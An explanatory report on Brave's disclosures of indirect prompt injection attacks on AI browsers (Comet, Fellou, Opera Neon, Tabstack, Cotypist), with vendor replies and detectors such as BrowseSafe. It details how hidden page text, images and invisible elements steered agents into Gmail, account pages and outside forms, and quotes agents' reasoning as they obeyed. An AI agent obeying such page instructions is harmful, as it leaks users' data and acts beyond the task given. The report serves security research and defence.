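# Brave's research on prompt injection in rival AI browsers

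## How an agentic browser works and what the same-origin policy protects

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the browser company Brave published working attacks on other companies' AI products: Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Opera Neon and Mozilla's Tabstack. In each attack, text that Brave's researchers placed on a web page took control of the AI agent reading it. The dispute is partly about how serious the flaws were and partly about Brave itself, which competes with these companies and has been building its own agent that must read the same untrusted pages.

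Brave's browser is free, blocks third-party ads and trackers by default, and includes an AI assistant called Leo. In *Agentic Browser Security*, the first post in the series, Brave employees Chaikin and Sahib put the company's users at nearly 100 million and described plans for Leo to book flights rather than only summarise pages about them. Perplexity competes with Brave in search, where it sells an AI search engine, and in browsers, where it offers Comet. Fellou is a start-up whose main product, an AI browser also called Fellou, competes directly with Brave's. Opera is a long-established browser maker, and its separate AI browser, Neon, was still in early access when Brave tested it in October 2025. Mozilla makes Firefox, which is aimed at the same privacy-minded users as Brave. Mozilla's Tabstack is a cloud service that developers call from their own programs when they want an agent to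 browse for them, so it competes only loosely with Brave's browser.

Outsiders had particular reason to examine Comet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed AI agents, gave Comet its highest autonomy rating because the browser works without approval steps once a user starts it. The survey also found no published third-party testing of Comet.

### One request, from click to action

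An agentic browser is a browser with a built-in AI agent that can read pages, navigate, click and type for the user. The agent usually appears in a side panel next to the page. The agent consists of a large language model, which generates text, and the ordinary code around the model, called the harness. The harness gives the model the page's content and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

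When a user opens a page and clicks "Summarize this page", the harness must first convert the page into input a model can process. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The harness can extract text, either from the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page's code or from the parallel tree that screen readers use, or it can take a screenshot. Some agents do both.

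The page content an agent receives can differ from what the user sees. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven agentic browsers early in 2026 and found that every agent could access text the user had scrolled out of view. ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read hidden page elements.

Next the harness writes the prompt, the full text that goes to the model. Most vendors don't show it, but Firefox displays it in the chat window. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner clicked the summary button on a test page titled "Alice's Page 1", Firefox produced a first-person message saying that the user was on that page with the text "My name is Alice. I like cats." selected, and asking for a concise summary with headings and bullet points. The chatbot receives the whole message as the user's own, although the page's author wrote the title and the selected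 text, and Mozilla's developers wrote the rest.

In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, a June 2026 post on its Insinuator blog, the security firm ERNW argued that chatbot providers screen emails and websites as potentially hostile but trust the user's message, so they also trust any page text inside that message. Firefox had one of the more cautious designs in the Washington tests. Its assistant received only the text of the outer page and took no actions on websites.

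The model then generates its output. For an ordinary summary, the harness prints the output in the side panel and stops. In an agentic browser, the output can also be an action. If the harness works from text, it numbers each element of the page, and when the model outputs "click" and the number 1582, the harness clicks element 1582. If it works from a screenshot, the model supplies coordinates. The harness performs the action, reads the resulting page and calls the model again.

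An agentic browser keeps a running record of the user's instructions, the pages the agent has read and its own responses, which *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the interaction history. Text from one site can therefore remain in the model's input after the agent has moved to another.

### Why page text can pass for an instruction

A user who clicks "Summarize this page" has not asked the browser to open their email. If the agent opens it anyway, the instruction came from another part of the prompt, most likely the page's content.

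Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by fixing the command in advance, so that the database engine can only treat the visitor's text as data. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some text as instructions and the rest as data. He thought developers would probably never fully eliminate the problem and advised them to limit the damage.

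Developers try to separate instructions from other text by dividing the prompt into labelled roles (the developer's system instructions, the user's messages, the output of tools such as a page reader) and training models to give some roles more authority than others. Page text belongs under the tool label, and the model should treat it as information rather than instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether the model's internal representations preserve these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each label in turn and trained classifiers on the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label.

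They then took a short conversation about gardening, removed its labels and wrapped all of it in the user label. Despite the user label, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning with a probability of 85 percent, and as user text with a probability of 2 percent.

That case study used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the measure also correlated with agents' behavior. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifiers found the least confusion about roles to 70 percent where they found the most. In another of the team's tests, all but one of the models followed a plain hidden command in 2 percent of attempts or fewer. That is not reliable protection, because an attacker can keep rewording the text and a public page may have thousands of readers with agents.

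Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content an AI system reads, such as a web page, so that the system follows them as if the user had given them. The text containing these instructions is called the payload. The attack is indirect because the attacker never types anything into the victim's assistant. In direct prompt injection, the user tries to subvert the model.

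The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first academic description of the indirect version. One of its cases was close to the one above. Microsoft's Edge browser had a Bing Chat sidebar that could read the open page, and the researchers found that instructions on the page, invisible to the user, changed the model's behaviour. They likened feeding retrieved text to a model to running arbitrary code. They also foresaw the danger of a personal assistant that could read a user's email and send messages, both of which an agentic browser can do.

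### Origins and the rule built on them

Browsers already had a defence against hostile pages that relies on a page's origin rather than on interpreting its content. The origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port in the page's web address. The scheme is the protocol, usually http or its encrypted form https. The host name identifies the server. The port is a numbered channel on that server, and most addresses leave it out because http defaults to 80 and https to 443. The four addresses below, split into their parts, follow examples from Wang and colleagues.

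| Address | Scheme | Host name | Port | Path to the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | http | www.example.com | 80 | /dir/page.html |
| B | http | www.example.com | 80 | /dir/page2.html |
| C | https | www.example.com | 443 | /dir/page.html |
| D | http | example.com | 80 | /dir/page.html |

Of the four addresses, only A and B share an origin. Their paths differ, but the path isn't part of the comparison. C may well show the same page as A, but its scheme and port are different. D doesn't match A or B because its host name lacks the "www", and it shares only its path with C.

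*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, explains why the encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site have separate origins. An attacker on the network can alter an unencrypted page in transit, and if both versions shared an origin, the altered page could access the encrypted one.

An origin identifies a server, however, and one server can host content from many people. Barth gives the example of a university that hosts all its students' personal pages on one server, so the pages share an origin. A stranger's comment on a forum also has the same origin as the forum's own text. Websites handle this by stripping executable code from users' posts, but Iqbal points out that an injected instruction in plain English contains no code to strip.

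The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts from one origin reading or changing content from another. The University of Washington dates it to 1995. If a user has an attacker's site open in one tab and a bank in another, a script on the attacker's page cannot read the balance, alter the bank's page or take its cookies. The same holds if the attacker's page shows the bank's page in a frame. *Same Origin Policy*, a page from W3C, the web's main standards body, describes the aim as letting people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

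The same-origin policy blocks a page from reading data from other origins. According to web.dev's *Same-origin policy*, a page may still generally embed images, scripts and frames from those origins, and its forms may send data to them. The policy therefore helps keep a hostile page from obtaining a secret, but does little to stop a page from sending out a secret it already holds.

Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) lets a site allow other origins to read its data. Suppose a script on a travel site requests flight times from an airline's server. The browser adds a header, a line of information sent with the request, that names the travel site's origin. The server's reply has its own header, which names the origin that may read the data or contains an asterisk if any origin may. If the travel site qualifies, the browser passes the reply to the script; otherwise, the script gets an error.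 Before sending a request that might change something on the server, the browser sends a "preflight" request to check whether the server allows the real one.

MDN's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)*, a reference page for web developers, describes how browsers leave cookies off a script's cross-origin requests by default. If a request is set to include them, the browser withholds the reply from the script unless the server that holds the private data permits access. To do so, the server must name the permitted origin explicitly, rather than use an asterisk to allow any origin, and state that it accepts credentials.

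Suppose the user copies a booking number from the airline's tab and pastes it into the travel site. This moves data between origins but breaks neither rule, because no script read anything across the boundary or sent a request that needed the airline's permission. Wang and colleagues distinguish automated transfers, which the policy controls, from manual copies, which the user knows about and has authorised. Leaving that route open was reasonable as long as a person did the copying.

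### Logged-in sessions and the reporting of flaws

The damage a hijacked agent can do depends heavily on where the user is logged in. Being logged in to a site, called having an authenticated session, lets the browser and any agent inside it act as the user there. After login, the site typically gives the browser a cookie containing a token, which the browser sends back with later requests. The token shows that a request comes from the user's browser, but not whether a person or an agent prompted it.

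In all seven products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested, the agent could access the personalised pages the user sees, although Atlas in Agent Mode could do so only after the user had switched it to a logged-in state. Researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits warned in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that a badly isolated agent exposes any service the user's browser can reach. This access is the basis for Chaikin and Sahib's best-known claim, that the same-origin policy and CORS become "effectively useless" once an agent follows a malicious page's instructions, because the agent works with the user's privileges on every site where the user is logged in.

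Researchers who find such a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report it privately to the vendor and publish it later, usually after allowing time for a fix. The report normally includes a proof of concept, which demonstrates the attack without harming real users. In the Tabstack case, for example, Brave reported the flaw on May 13, 2026, Mozilla confirmed it the next day, and on June 1 Mozilla deployed a fix that Brave then checked. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* and Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* give the same dates.

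Coordinated disclosure requires the vendor's cooperation. Trail of Bits did not name the products it attacked because their makers declined to take part, so its results are hard for others to check against a particular browser. Brave named the product in every case, which let vendors respond publicly and other researchers test the same software, though each post also told Brave's readers about a fault in a competitor's product.

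## Brave's case: the attacks it demonstrated on Comet, Fellou, Opera Neon and Tabstack

Chaikin and Sahib found their first flaw in a rival's browser in the summer of 2025, while comparing their plans for Brave's own agent, Leo, with existing products. These included Comet and Nanobrowser, an extension that adds an AI agent to Chrome. They noticed that Comet would follow instructions left on a web page. By June 2026 Brave had published four posts describing six attacks, two on Comet and one each on Fellou, Opera Neon, Tabstack and Cotypist, an autocomplete program for the Mac.

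The August 2025 post was mostly about Comet. Two months later, Chaikin and Sahib called indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers" in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Sahib wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on his own website, that the later disclosures had proved the Comet flaw "wasn't a one-off case of bad security practices".

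Brave claims that the same fault appears in products from different companies, and the attacks are direct evidence of that. It also claims that the fault comes from the way all these products work, so even a careful vendor's product would have it. This second claim needs an explanation as well as examples.

### From a Reddit comment to a Perplexity account

In the August 2025 attack, the attacker writes instructions in a comment on a Reddit post and puts them behind a spoiler tag, which covers the text until a reader clicks on it. The victim's only actions are to open the post and click Comet's "Summarize the current webpage" button. The covered text is still in the page, so Comet's assistant receives it when it processes the page.

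Following the instructions in the comment, the agent opens the user's account page on Perplexity's site and reads the email address there. It then needs a one-time password, a short code that Perplexity can email to people to log them in. The victim is already logged in, so the site has no reason to send one. Chaikin got around this by adding a dot to the end of the host name in Perplexity's address.

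A final dot in a domain name marks the name as complete, so the address with the dot leads to the same server as the address without it. But browsers compare host names as text and treat the dotted name as a different host, so the browser leaves out the cookies that hold the existing login. Perplexity's server then returns the login form, as it would for a new visitor. The agent enters the email address, and Perplexity sends the code.

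The agent then opens Gmail, where the user is also logged in, and reads the code. It replies to the attacker's Reddit comment with the email address and the code. The attacker enters both on Perplexity's site and takes over the account.

Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail each receive ordinary requests from the user's own browser, so the attacker never has to break into any of them. The attacker doesn't need a website either, because Reddit is used both to deliver the instructions and to send back the stolen data. Chaikin and Sahib mention that an attacker who does own a site can also hide instructions in white text on a white background or in comments in the page's code. Because the demonstration used Reddit, avoiding suspicious sites would not have protected the victim.

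The full account takeover works only if the victim is logged in to Gmail, Perplexity and, because the agent posts a reply, Reddit. The attacker must also use the code before it expires and before another reader of the thread does. Many Comet users probably meet the login conditions, since Comet is Perplexity's own browser and Gmail is very common. An attacker who only wanted the email address would need neither the Gmail login nor the code.

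Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which Brave retested the next day and found incomplete. On August 11 Brave gave notice that it would publish, and on August 13 its final test suggested that the flaw was fixed. Brave published its post on August 20. Chaikin and Sahib later updated it to say that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and that they had reported it again.

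The fix passed Brave's test and then failed. This can happen because a retest with a known payload shows only that this payload no longer works, and an attacker can write another.

### A picture, a visit and a transparent line of text

Comet also lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. For the attack that Brave published in October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image as faint light blue text on a yellow background. People can barely see the text, but software can still distinguish it because its colour values differ measurably from the background's.

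The programmer Simon Willison described Brave's demonstration in a blog note with the same title as Brave's post, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. The picture showed a yellow wall with shuttered windows, and the user asked who the author was. The agent followed the hidden text instead. It opened the Perplexity account page, found the user's email address, and opened a page on another server with the email address in the URL. A server can record every URL that browsers request from it, so the visit alone was enough to deliver the data.

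Brave did not establish how the words got from the picture to the model. Chaikin and Sahib thought Comet might use optical character recognition, in which a separate program turns pictures of letters into text, but they couldn't check because Comet's code isn't public. Perplexity might instead have given the picture to a model that reads images directly. The possible fixes depend on which method Comet used. With optical character recognition, Perplexity could scan the extracted text or mark it as untrusted before the model receives it. If the model reads the image itself, there is no extracted text to scan.

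Either way, a filter on the text of web pages would have missed this attack. But the victim has to do more than in the Reddit attack, because they have to take a screenshot of the page where the attacker has placed the image.

Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions, the only attack in Brave's four posts that partly failed. But it treated visible text on a page as trustworthy, and it sent a page's content to the model as soon as the user asked the agent to go there. Fellou's users therefore had to do less for an attack to work, since they didn't have to ask for a summary or any other help with the page.

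In the demonstration, the user told Fellou to open the researchers' page. The agent loaded it, opened Gmail, read the subject line of the most recent email, and then opened a URL on the researchers' server that contained the subject line. Some services put login codes in the subject line, and an agent that can read it can usually read the message too. Willison considered this attack "even worse" than the screenshot attack.

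The attacker's instructions on the Fellou page were addressed to an agent that had been asked for a summary. Nobody had asked for one, but the agent carried out the instructions anyway. According to Willison's transcription of its notes in the side panel, it observed that the page contained important instructions about summarising it, listed the steps, and went straight on to Gmail. Fellou did not stop to ask for permission, though a user reading the side panel closely could have followed the whole attack.

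In *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack that hid instructions in a page element with its opacity set to zero. A browser draws such an element as completely transparent, but its text stays in the page's code, which Neon's assistant read. When the user asked for a summary, the agent went to the user's Opera account page, took the email address and sent it to the attacker's server.

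Chaikin and Sahib compared the Neon attack with the Comet attack, in which the agent had also fetched an email address from the browser maker's account page. Such a page is a convenient target for a demonstration because the browser's users are likely to be logged in there. Chaikin and Sahib added that the same method could extract credit card details from a user logged in to a bank, but they did not demonstrate this on any product.

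Brave reported the Neon flaw on October 14, 2025, through Bugcrowd, which collects bug reports for companies. Opera closed the report three days later as "Not Applicable". On October 20 it told Brave that the dismissal had been a mistake and asked for more time. According to Opera, Brave had planned to publish the next day but agreed to wait. On October 21 Brave published the screenshot and Fellou attacks without the Neon attack, tested Opera's fix, and found that the Neon attack no longer worked. Opera described the flaw publicly on October 23. Brave's own post followed on October 31, according to its index page for the series, *Security & Privacy in Agentic Browsing* (2025).

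### Tabstack and its reasoning traces

In June 2026 Brave extended its research beyond side-panel browsers to two recently released products, Tabstack and Cotypist. Tabstack's agents run in the cloud, while Cotypist's model runs on the user's own computer. Brave chose the two to test whether local AI avoids prompt injection.

Brave's researchers asked Tabstack's agent to summarize a page they controlled. They had put instructions on the page in invisible text, using white letters on a white background or zero-width characters. The instructions were to open a form, enter the conversation history, submit the form, and present a message from the attacker's page as the summary.

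The agent went to a form on an outside site, filled it with the user's original message and the context it had built up during the task, and submitted it to Brave's server. It never summarised the page, asked for confirmation or mentioned the conflict with its task. The instruction about a replacement summary would have made a real attack harder to notice, because the developer would have received some text in reply. But Brave's list of the agent's actions ends with the submission, so it is unclear whether that instruction worked.

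The conversation stolen in this test contained little more than a request to summarise a page. A developer's real tasks might include customers' names or internal documents, and the same form would have captured those. But the demonstration did not involve the logged-in accounts that made the attacks on Comet, Fellou and Neon so worrying. Tabstack has an optional setting that lets developers write limits on the agent's behaviour in ordinary language. It is off by default, and Brave did not report a test with it on.

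Unlike the earlier posts, the Tabstack post includes extracts from the agent's reasoning traces, the notes a model generates about its task as it works. Brave printed three, from when the agent decided to leave the page, filled in the form and submitted it. In the first, the model wrote that it had "identified a directive within the initial content" and would go to the linked page to produce the summary. In the second, it stated its current objective as copying the conversation into the form. By the third, the only remaining step was to click the submit button.

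Brave concluded that the model was working as designed when it sent data to a stranger's form, and that it had taken the page's instructions for a legitimate part of the job. Mozilla examined the traces itself and agreed. The traces make it unlikely that the agent clicked the wrong element or lost the original task in a long prompt, because each extract correctly describes the step that followed and the first still mentions the summary.

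The traces fit less well with another statement in Brave's post, that the model "cannot distinguish the provenance of what it reads". In its notes, the model correctly identified the web page as the source of the directive, but it then followed the directive as if the user had written it. This suggests that the model misjudged how much authority the page should have. Fellou's side panel had shown much the same thing eight months earlier. If this interpretation is right, clearer labels on page text will help less than one might hope, since a model can identify the source of an instruction and still obey it.

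That reading needs some caution, because a model's written reasoning isn't a dependable record of the computation behind its output. The extracts are also short, polished paragraphs with headings, like the summaries that some AI companies provide in place of the full reasoning, and Brave did not say whether they were summaries.

### Cotypist and the limits of the local case

Cotypist suggests the user's next words in any Mac application, and the user presses Tab to accept them. Brave's researchers put an instruction into a document on the computer. When they typed a sentence about the weather in London, Cotypist suggested the word "banana". They also got it to display the user's credentials as a suggestion.

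This is by far the weakest of the six attacks, and Brave itself described the risk as more manageable. Cotypist can't open a website or send anything, so a password would reach an attacker only if Cotypist suggested it, the user accepted the suggestion, and the attacker could read the message or document containing it. The attacker would also have to get the planted document onto the user's computer first. Brave did not explain how the credentials got into the model's input, so it is hard to judge how often this could happen.

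Cotypist does show that running a model locally does not stop it from following instructions in a document. Some users assume that local AI is safe because it keeps their data on their own machine and away from a cloud provider, but that does not prevent prompt injection. Brave added that local models are usually less powerful and so may be worse at telling an attacker's instructions from the user's, but it offered no comparison to support this. The danger is much smaller in Cotypist's case because the program cannot act, and a local agent with control of a browser would not have that protection.

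On June 4, 2026, Brave told both makers that it would soon publish the post and sent each the relevant section, which both confirmed was accurate. The post must have appeared within the next few days, because on June 9 the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026) described it as newly published. As of early December 2026, it appears to be Brave's latest disclosure of this kind.

### The six attacks side by side

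The table uses Brave's own dates. The last column records whether Brave confirmed a fix.

| Product | Where the text was | What the user did | What the agent or program did | Reported | Published | Days between | Fix confirmed by Brave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet (summary) | Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag | Clicked the summary button | Posted the user's email address and login code on Reddit | July 25, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 26 | At first, then found incomplete |
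| Comet (screenshot) | Faint blue text on yellow in an image | Took a screenshot and asked a question | Sent the user's email address to an outside server | October 1, 2025 | October 21, 2025 | 20 | None recorded |
| Fellou | Visible text on the page | Asked the agent to open the page | Sent the title of the latest email to an outside server | August 20, 2025 | October 21, 2025 | 62 | None recorded |
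| Opera Neon | Transparent page element | Asked for a summary | Sent the user's email address to an outside server | October 14, 2025 | October 31, 2025 | 17 | Yes |
| Tabstack | Invisible text on the page | Asked for a summary | Submitted the conversation through an outside form | May 13, 2026 | June 4–9, 2026 | 22–27 | Yes |
| Cotypist | Document on the computer | Typed a sentence | Suggested a planted word and the user's credentials | June 1, 2026 | June 4–9, 2026 | 3–8 | None recorded |

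Brave published three of the six attacks without recording a fix. Its timeline for Fellou lists only the report and the publication two months later, with no reply from the company. For the Comet screenshot attack, Brave reported the flaw on October 1, gave notice the next day that it would publish, and did so less than three weeks later. Willison said at the time he couldn't tell from Brave's post whether either company had dealt with the problem. The demonstrations showed the text of both payloads, so anyone who wanted to repeat the attacks had most of what they needed.

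The two entries marked "yes" also deserve some caution. Chaikin and Sahib wrote that they had verified Opera's fix for Neon before publishing, but in their timeline they wrote that the flaw "appears to be patched". They had used the same words about Comet before further testing showed otherwise.

### Why Brave calls the fault systemic

The best argument for Brave's view is that the attacks worked on products with little in common, made by companies of very different age and business. The attackers' text arrived as a comment on someone else's site, as a picture, as ordinary visible writing and as transparent markup. One user clicked a button, while another only asked to visit a page. Carelessness at Perplexity would not explain why the attacks kept working on other companies' products.

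Chaikin and Sahib found that the browsers did share two traits: each built its prompts without a clear boundary between the user's request and text from the web, and each let the resulting output control a browser with the user's logins. Both conditions matter, and an agentic browser combines them by design. A chatbot that follows instructions on a page but can't act will mostly produce a bad summary, while a web page has no way to influence an agent that receives only the user's words, even if that agent has wide powers.

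In June 2026, Brave went further and concluded that any product that puts trusted and untrusted text together carries the risk of prompt injection, wherever the model runs, and that nobody can fully solve the problem with current language models. Both kinds of text share one context window, the stretch of text a model can process at once, with no reliable boundary between them. An attacker's text takes effect because models are meant to follow instructions, and developers cannot simply train that tendency away without making the model less useful. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier, so this part of the case doesn't rest on Brave's own tests.

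Comet's history also fits the argument. Perplexity's first fix failed within a day, its next one failed after publication, and in October the researchers attacked Comet successfully again, this time through an image. One would expect these failures if each fix blocked a particular route while the model still treated page text as a possible source of instructions. But a company that was slow to fix an ordinary bug could have a similar record, so Comet alone would not settle the question, and the other products are stronger evidence.

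Brave changed its account of who was responsible. In August 2025 Chaikin and Sahib traced the flaw to the way Comet built its prompts, and listed measures that they thought "could have prevented attacks of this nature". By June 2026 Brave mainly blamed the architecture of language models. The two accounts are compatible, since the August post already warned that a model's output remains unsafe once it has read an untrusted page, but they assign blame differently. If the cause is how a browser builds its prompts, Perplexity did a poor job and a better engineering team could have avoided the flaw. If the cause is the models, every vendor has the problem, including Brave, and vendors differ mainly in how much damage they let a deceived agent do. Brave acknowledged this when it released its own agent for testing, calling agentic browsing "inherently dangerous" and citing its disclosures about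 other companies as evidence.

Brave's examples alone cannot support a claim about an "entire category". Brave wrote about products it had managed to attack, and never published a list of those it had tried. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib named Nanobrowser as one of the products they had examined, but reported no result for it. Without a record of failed attacks, nobody can work out from Brave's posts what share of agentic browsers had the flaw. The explanation about context windows extends the claim to products that Brave didn't test. It supports the conclusion that they are all exposed to some degree, but not that they are all equally easy to attack, and Fellou's partial resistance to hidden text suggests that they are not.

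Brave often warns in its posts about banks, health care providers and corporate systems, and claims that the agent's access makes the same-origin policy useless. In the demonstrations, the researchers took only email addresses, one login code, the title of an email and a short conversation. The login code is the most serious item, because it gave the attacker control of an account. A similar attack on a bank account is plausible, since the agent opens one logged-in page in much the same way as another. But Brave did not test two possible obstacles: many banks ask for further confirmation before they move money, and a model may be more likely to refuse an instruction to make a payment than one to look up an email address.

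### The missing numbers

Brave did not publish how many times it tried any of the six attacks, or how many attempts succeeded. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a recording of one successful attack does not show whether the method works every time or only rarely. Opera could reproduce the attack on Neon in only 10 percent of its attempts.

One successful attack is enough to show that the flaw exists. Security researchers have traditionally relied on single demonstrations because an ordinary software bug that works once will usually work again under the same conditions. But a single demonstration can't show whether Comet was more dangerous than Neon, or whether a fix lowered the risk without removing it.

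Brave also did not name the models behind the products or give the version of each browser it tested. Companies often replace the models in these products, sometimes without announcing it, and a newer model may resist an injection that worked on an older one. If another team repeated the Fellou attack a month later and failed, it would not know whether Fellou had fixed its harness or switched models, or whether the attack had failed by chance.

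Brave could not have supplied all of this. It tested other companies' products from the outside, so it could not see the code that assembled Comet's prompts or, in some cases, which model was answering. But it could have reported the number of attempts and the version of each browser on the day of the test. It also had the Tabstack traces and could have published, for comparison, those from a run in which the agent ignored the hidden text, if there was one. They would have shown what the model wrote about the page's instructions when it refused them.

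## The vendors' replies: fixes, disputed severity and a 10 percent success rate

No vendor that answered Brave denied that the attack on its product worked. Perplexity, Opera, Mozilla and Cotypist's developers all accepted the reports, and the first three announced fixes. Fellou does not appear to have replied in public. The vendors' case is that outsiders found flaws in young products and reported them privately, and that the companies fixed them before anyone was known to have been harmed. Brave's posts don't contradict the last point, since none names a victim. The two sides disagree about whether the fixes worked and how dangerous the flaws were.

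### What Perplexity meant by "fixed"

Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" about the August 2025 attack, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The company credited its bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and said it had worked directly with Brave on the fix. Brave's last test before publication had also suggested that the vulnerability was fixed, but its later tests did not. The companies could both be right if Perplexity meant only the payload Brave had submitted.

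Perplexity already knew of such attacks. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned in April 2025, before Comet's release. The auditors built pages that made the assistant send the user's Gmail messages to an outside server when the user asked for a summary. One page imitated a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out bots, and contained instructions to copy the text of an "abuse detection page", which redirected to Gmail. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

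Comet launched on July 9, 2025. Sixteen days later Brave reported an attack that also began with a request for a summary and read the user's Gmail. Perplexity may well have blocked every page the auditors built, but the same general method still worked.

One of the audit's findings suggests how this can happen. A test page contained a fake system warning in which the auditors had accidentally misspelled three words. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it, but when they restored the typos, the attack worked. Anyone who had tested only the corrected page would have concluded that Comet was safe from the attack.

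Perplexity was less receptive to some other researchers. The security firm LayerX reported in August 2025 that a single crafted link could make Comet leak emails and calendar data. Perplexity allegedly saw "no security impact", PPC Land writes. After another firm, SquareX, reported a flaw in an extension built into Comet, Perplexity called the report "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. Perplexity objected that the attack needed a person to do the work and to switch on developer mode. It also declined the University of Washington team's report on the team's 2026 tests.

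It is unclear whether Perplexity fixed the screenshot flaw. Brave's timeline includes no reply from the company. Perplexity's security team published *Mitigating Prompt Injection in Comet* on October 22, the day after Brave disclosed the attack, but PPC Land found no public account from Perplexity of which flaws it had fixed and which remained.

### BrowseSafe and the attacks it misses

In November 2025, researchers at Perplexity and Purdue University described a technical defence in *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025). The system first marks every tool that can bring outside content to the agent, such as the page reader or the email reader. When a marked tool returns something, the system discards any AI-written summary, because an injection may already have influenced it, and passes the raw text to a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise injections.

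The system splits long pages into chunks and blocks the whole page if it flags any chunk. The agent then receives a placeholder notice that the content was blocked. The notice leaves out the payload so that the agent can't fall for the attack while explaining it to the user, and the attacker learns nothing from the agent's reply. Zhang and colleagues also propose sending borderline cases to a slower, more capable model.

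They tested the classifier on 3,680 pages, about half of which contained attacks the team had generated. It caught 84.1 percent of the attacks, and 97.8 percent of the pages it flagged contained one. It took less than a second per page, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, took more than 20 seconds.

The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* gave the detection rate as 91 percent and concluded that nearly 10 percent of attacks still got through. The 91 percent figure matches the classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages let through. Nearly all the harmless pages passed, which raised the average, but the classifier missed 16 percent of the attacks.

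Perplexity could catch more attacks by making the classifier flag pages more readily, but it would then block more harmless pages. Zhang and colleagues chose a setting meant to flag 1 percent of harmless pages. But an agent may read dozens of pages in a single task. If errors on different pages are independent, an agent that reads 50 harmless pages has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

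The classifier also did worse on attacks in unfamiliar places. Zhang and colleagues trained a version without examples of certain placements, such as a page's footer or a hidden form field, and tested it on them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.905 to 0.788. Across more than 20 models, instructions worked into a page's visible paragraphs were much harder to detect than instructions in hidden code. Brave had seen something similar in Fellou, which resisted some hidden text but obeyed visible text.

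Zhang and colleagues left images out of both the defence and the tests, although Brave had published its screenshot attack on Comet five weeks earlier. In October 2026, Perplexity's researchers presented a detector for full-page screenshots in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Their scores imply that it caught about 93 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 6 percent of harmless pages.

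The same paper gives a good reason to use a separate detector. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to carry out tasks on pages with injections and, in a separate test, to say whether the same pages contained an attack. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack in the other test. The models could often recognise an injection when asked to look for one, but they did not reliably use that ability while working on another task.

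Both papers measure whether software can detect an attack on a page. Their detection scores don't measure the share of attacks that would succeed against Comet itself, because that depends on what the agent does with the attacks the software misses.

### Six days or one

Opera said Brave submitted its report on Neon on the evening of October 14, 2025, with a detailed proof of concept. According to Opera, "the system" then rejected the report as a placeholder because it lacked detailed written steps for reproducing the attack, and Opera's team didn't notice it.

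This fits the "Not Applicable" notice Brave received. A video, for example, can be a detailed proof of concept without written instructions. Opera didn't say whether "the system" was software or a person sorting submissions.

Opera's team found the report at about 11:30 UTC on October 20, during a routine check of rejected submissions. The company had a fix in production by 22:17, and Brave confirmed early the next morning that its attack no longer worked. Opera therefore says it dealt with the problem the same day, though the fix came six days after Brave submitted the report. If Opera had checked its rejected reports two days later, it might have learned of the flaw from Brave's blog, given Brave's planned publication date.

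Opera rated the flaw "low-risk". In their post about it, Chaikin and Sahib used the word "terrifying" to describe an agent that can act across everything a person does in a browser. The assessments differed partly because Opera rated one attack that took an email address from a browser still in limited testing, while Chaikin and Sahib considered what an attacker could go on to do with the same access.

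Opera based its rating partly on protections already in Neon, which it had described in a separate security post. Neon keeps each project in its own workspace, called a Task, which can't read tabs in other Tasks. The agent generally asks for confirmation before buying or downloading anything. Opera's blocklist also prevents it from opening certain high-risk sites, such as banks.

Neither the workspaces nor the confirmations stopped Brave's attack. The agent opened the Opera account page itself, so it did not need access to another Task, and it sent out an email address without buying or downloading anything. The blocklist addresses Brave's concerns better. Chaikin and Sahib had warned that the same attack could take credit card details from a bank's site, but Neon's agent should be unable to open that site if the bank is on the list. Brave did not test this. The list would do little to protect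 someone whose bank is not on it or whose most sensitive information is in their email. Opera acknowledged that no safeguard could eliminate the risk of prompt injection.

### What a 10 percent success rate means

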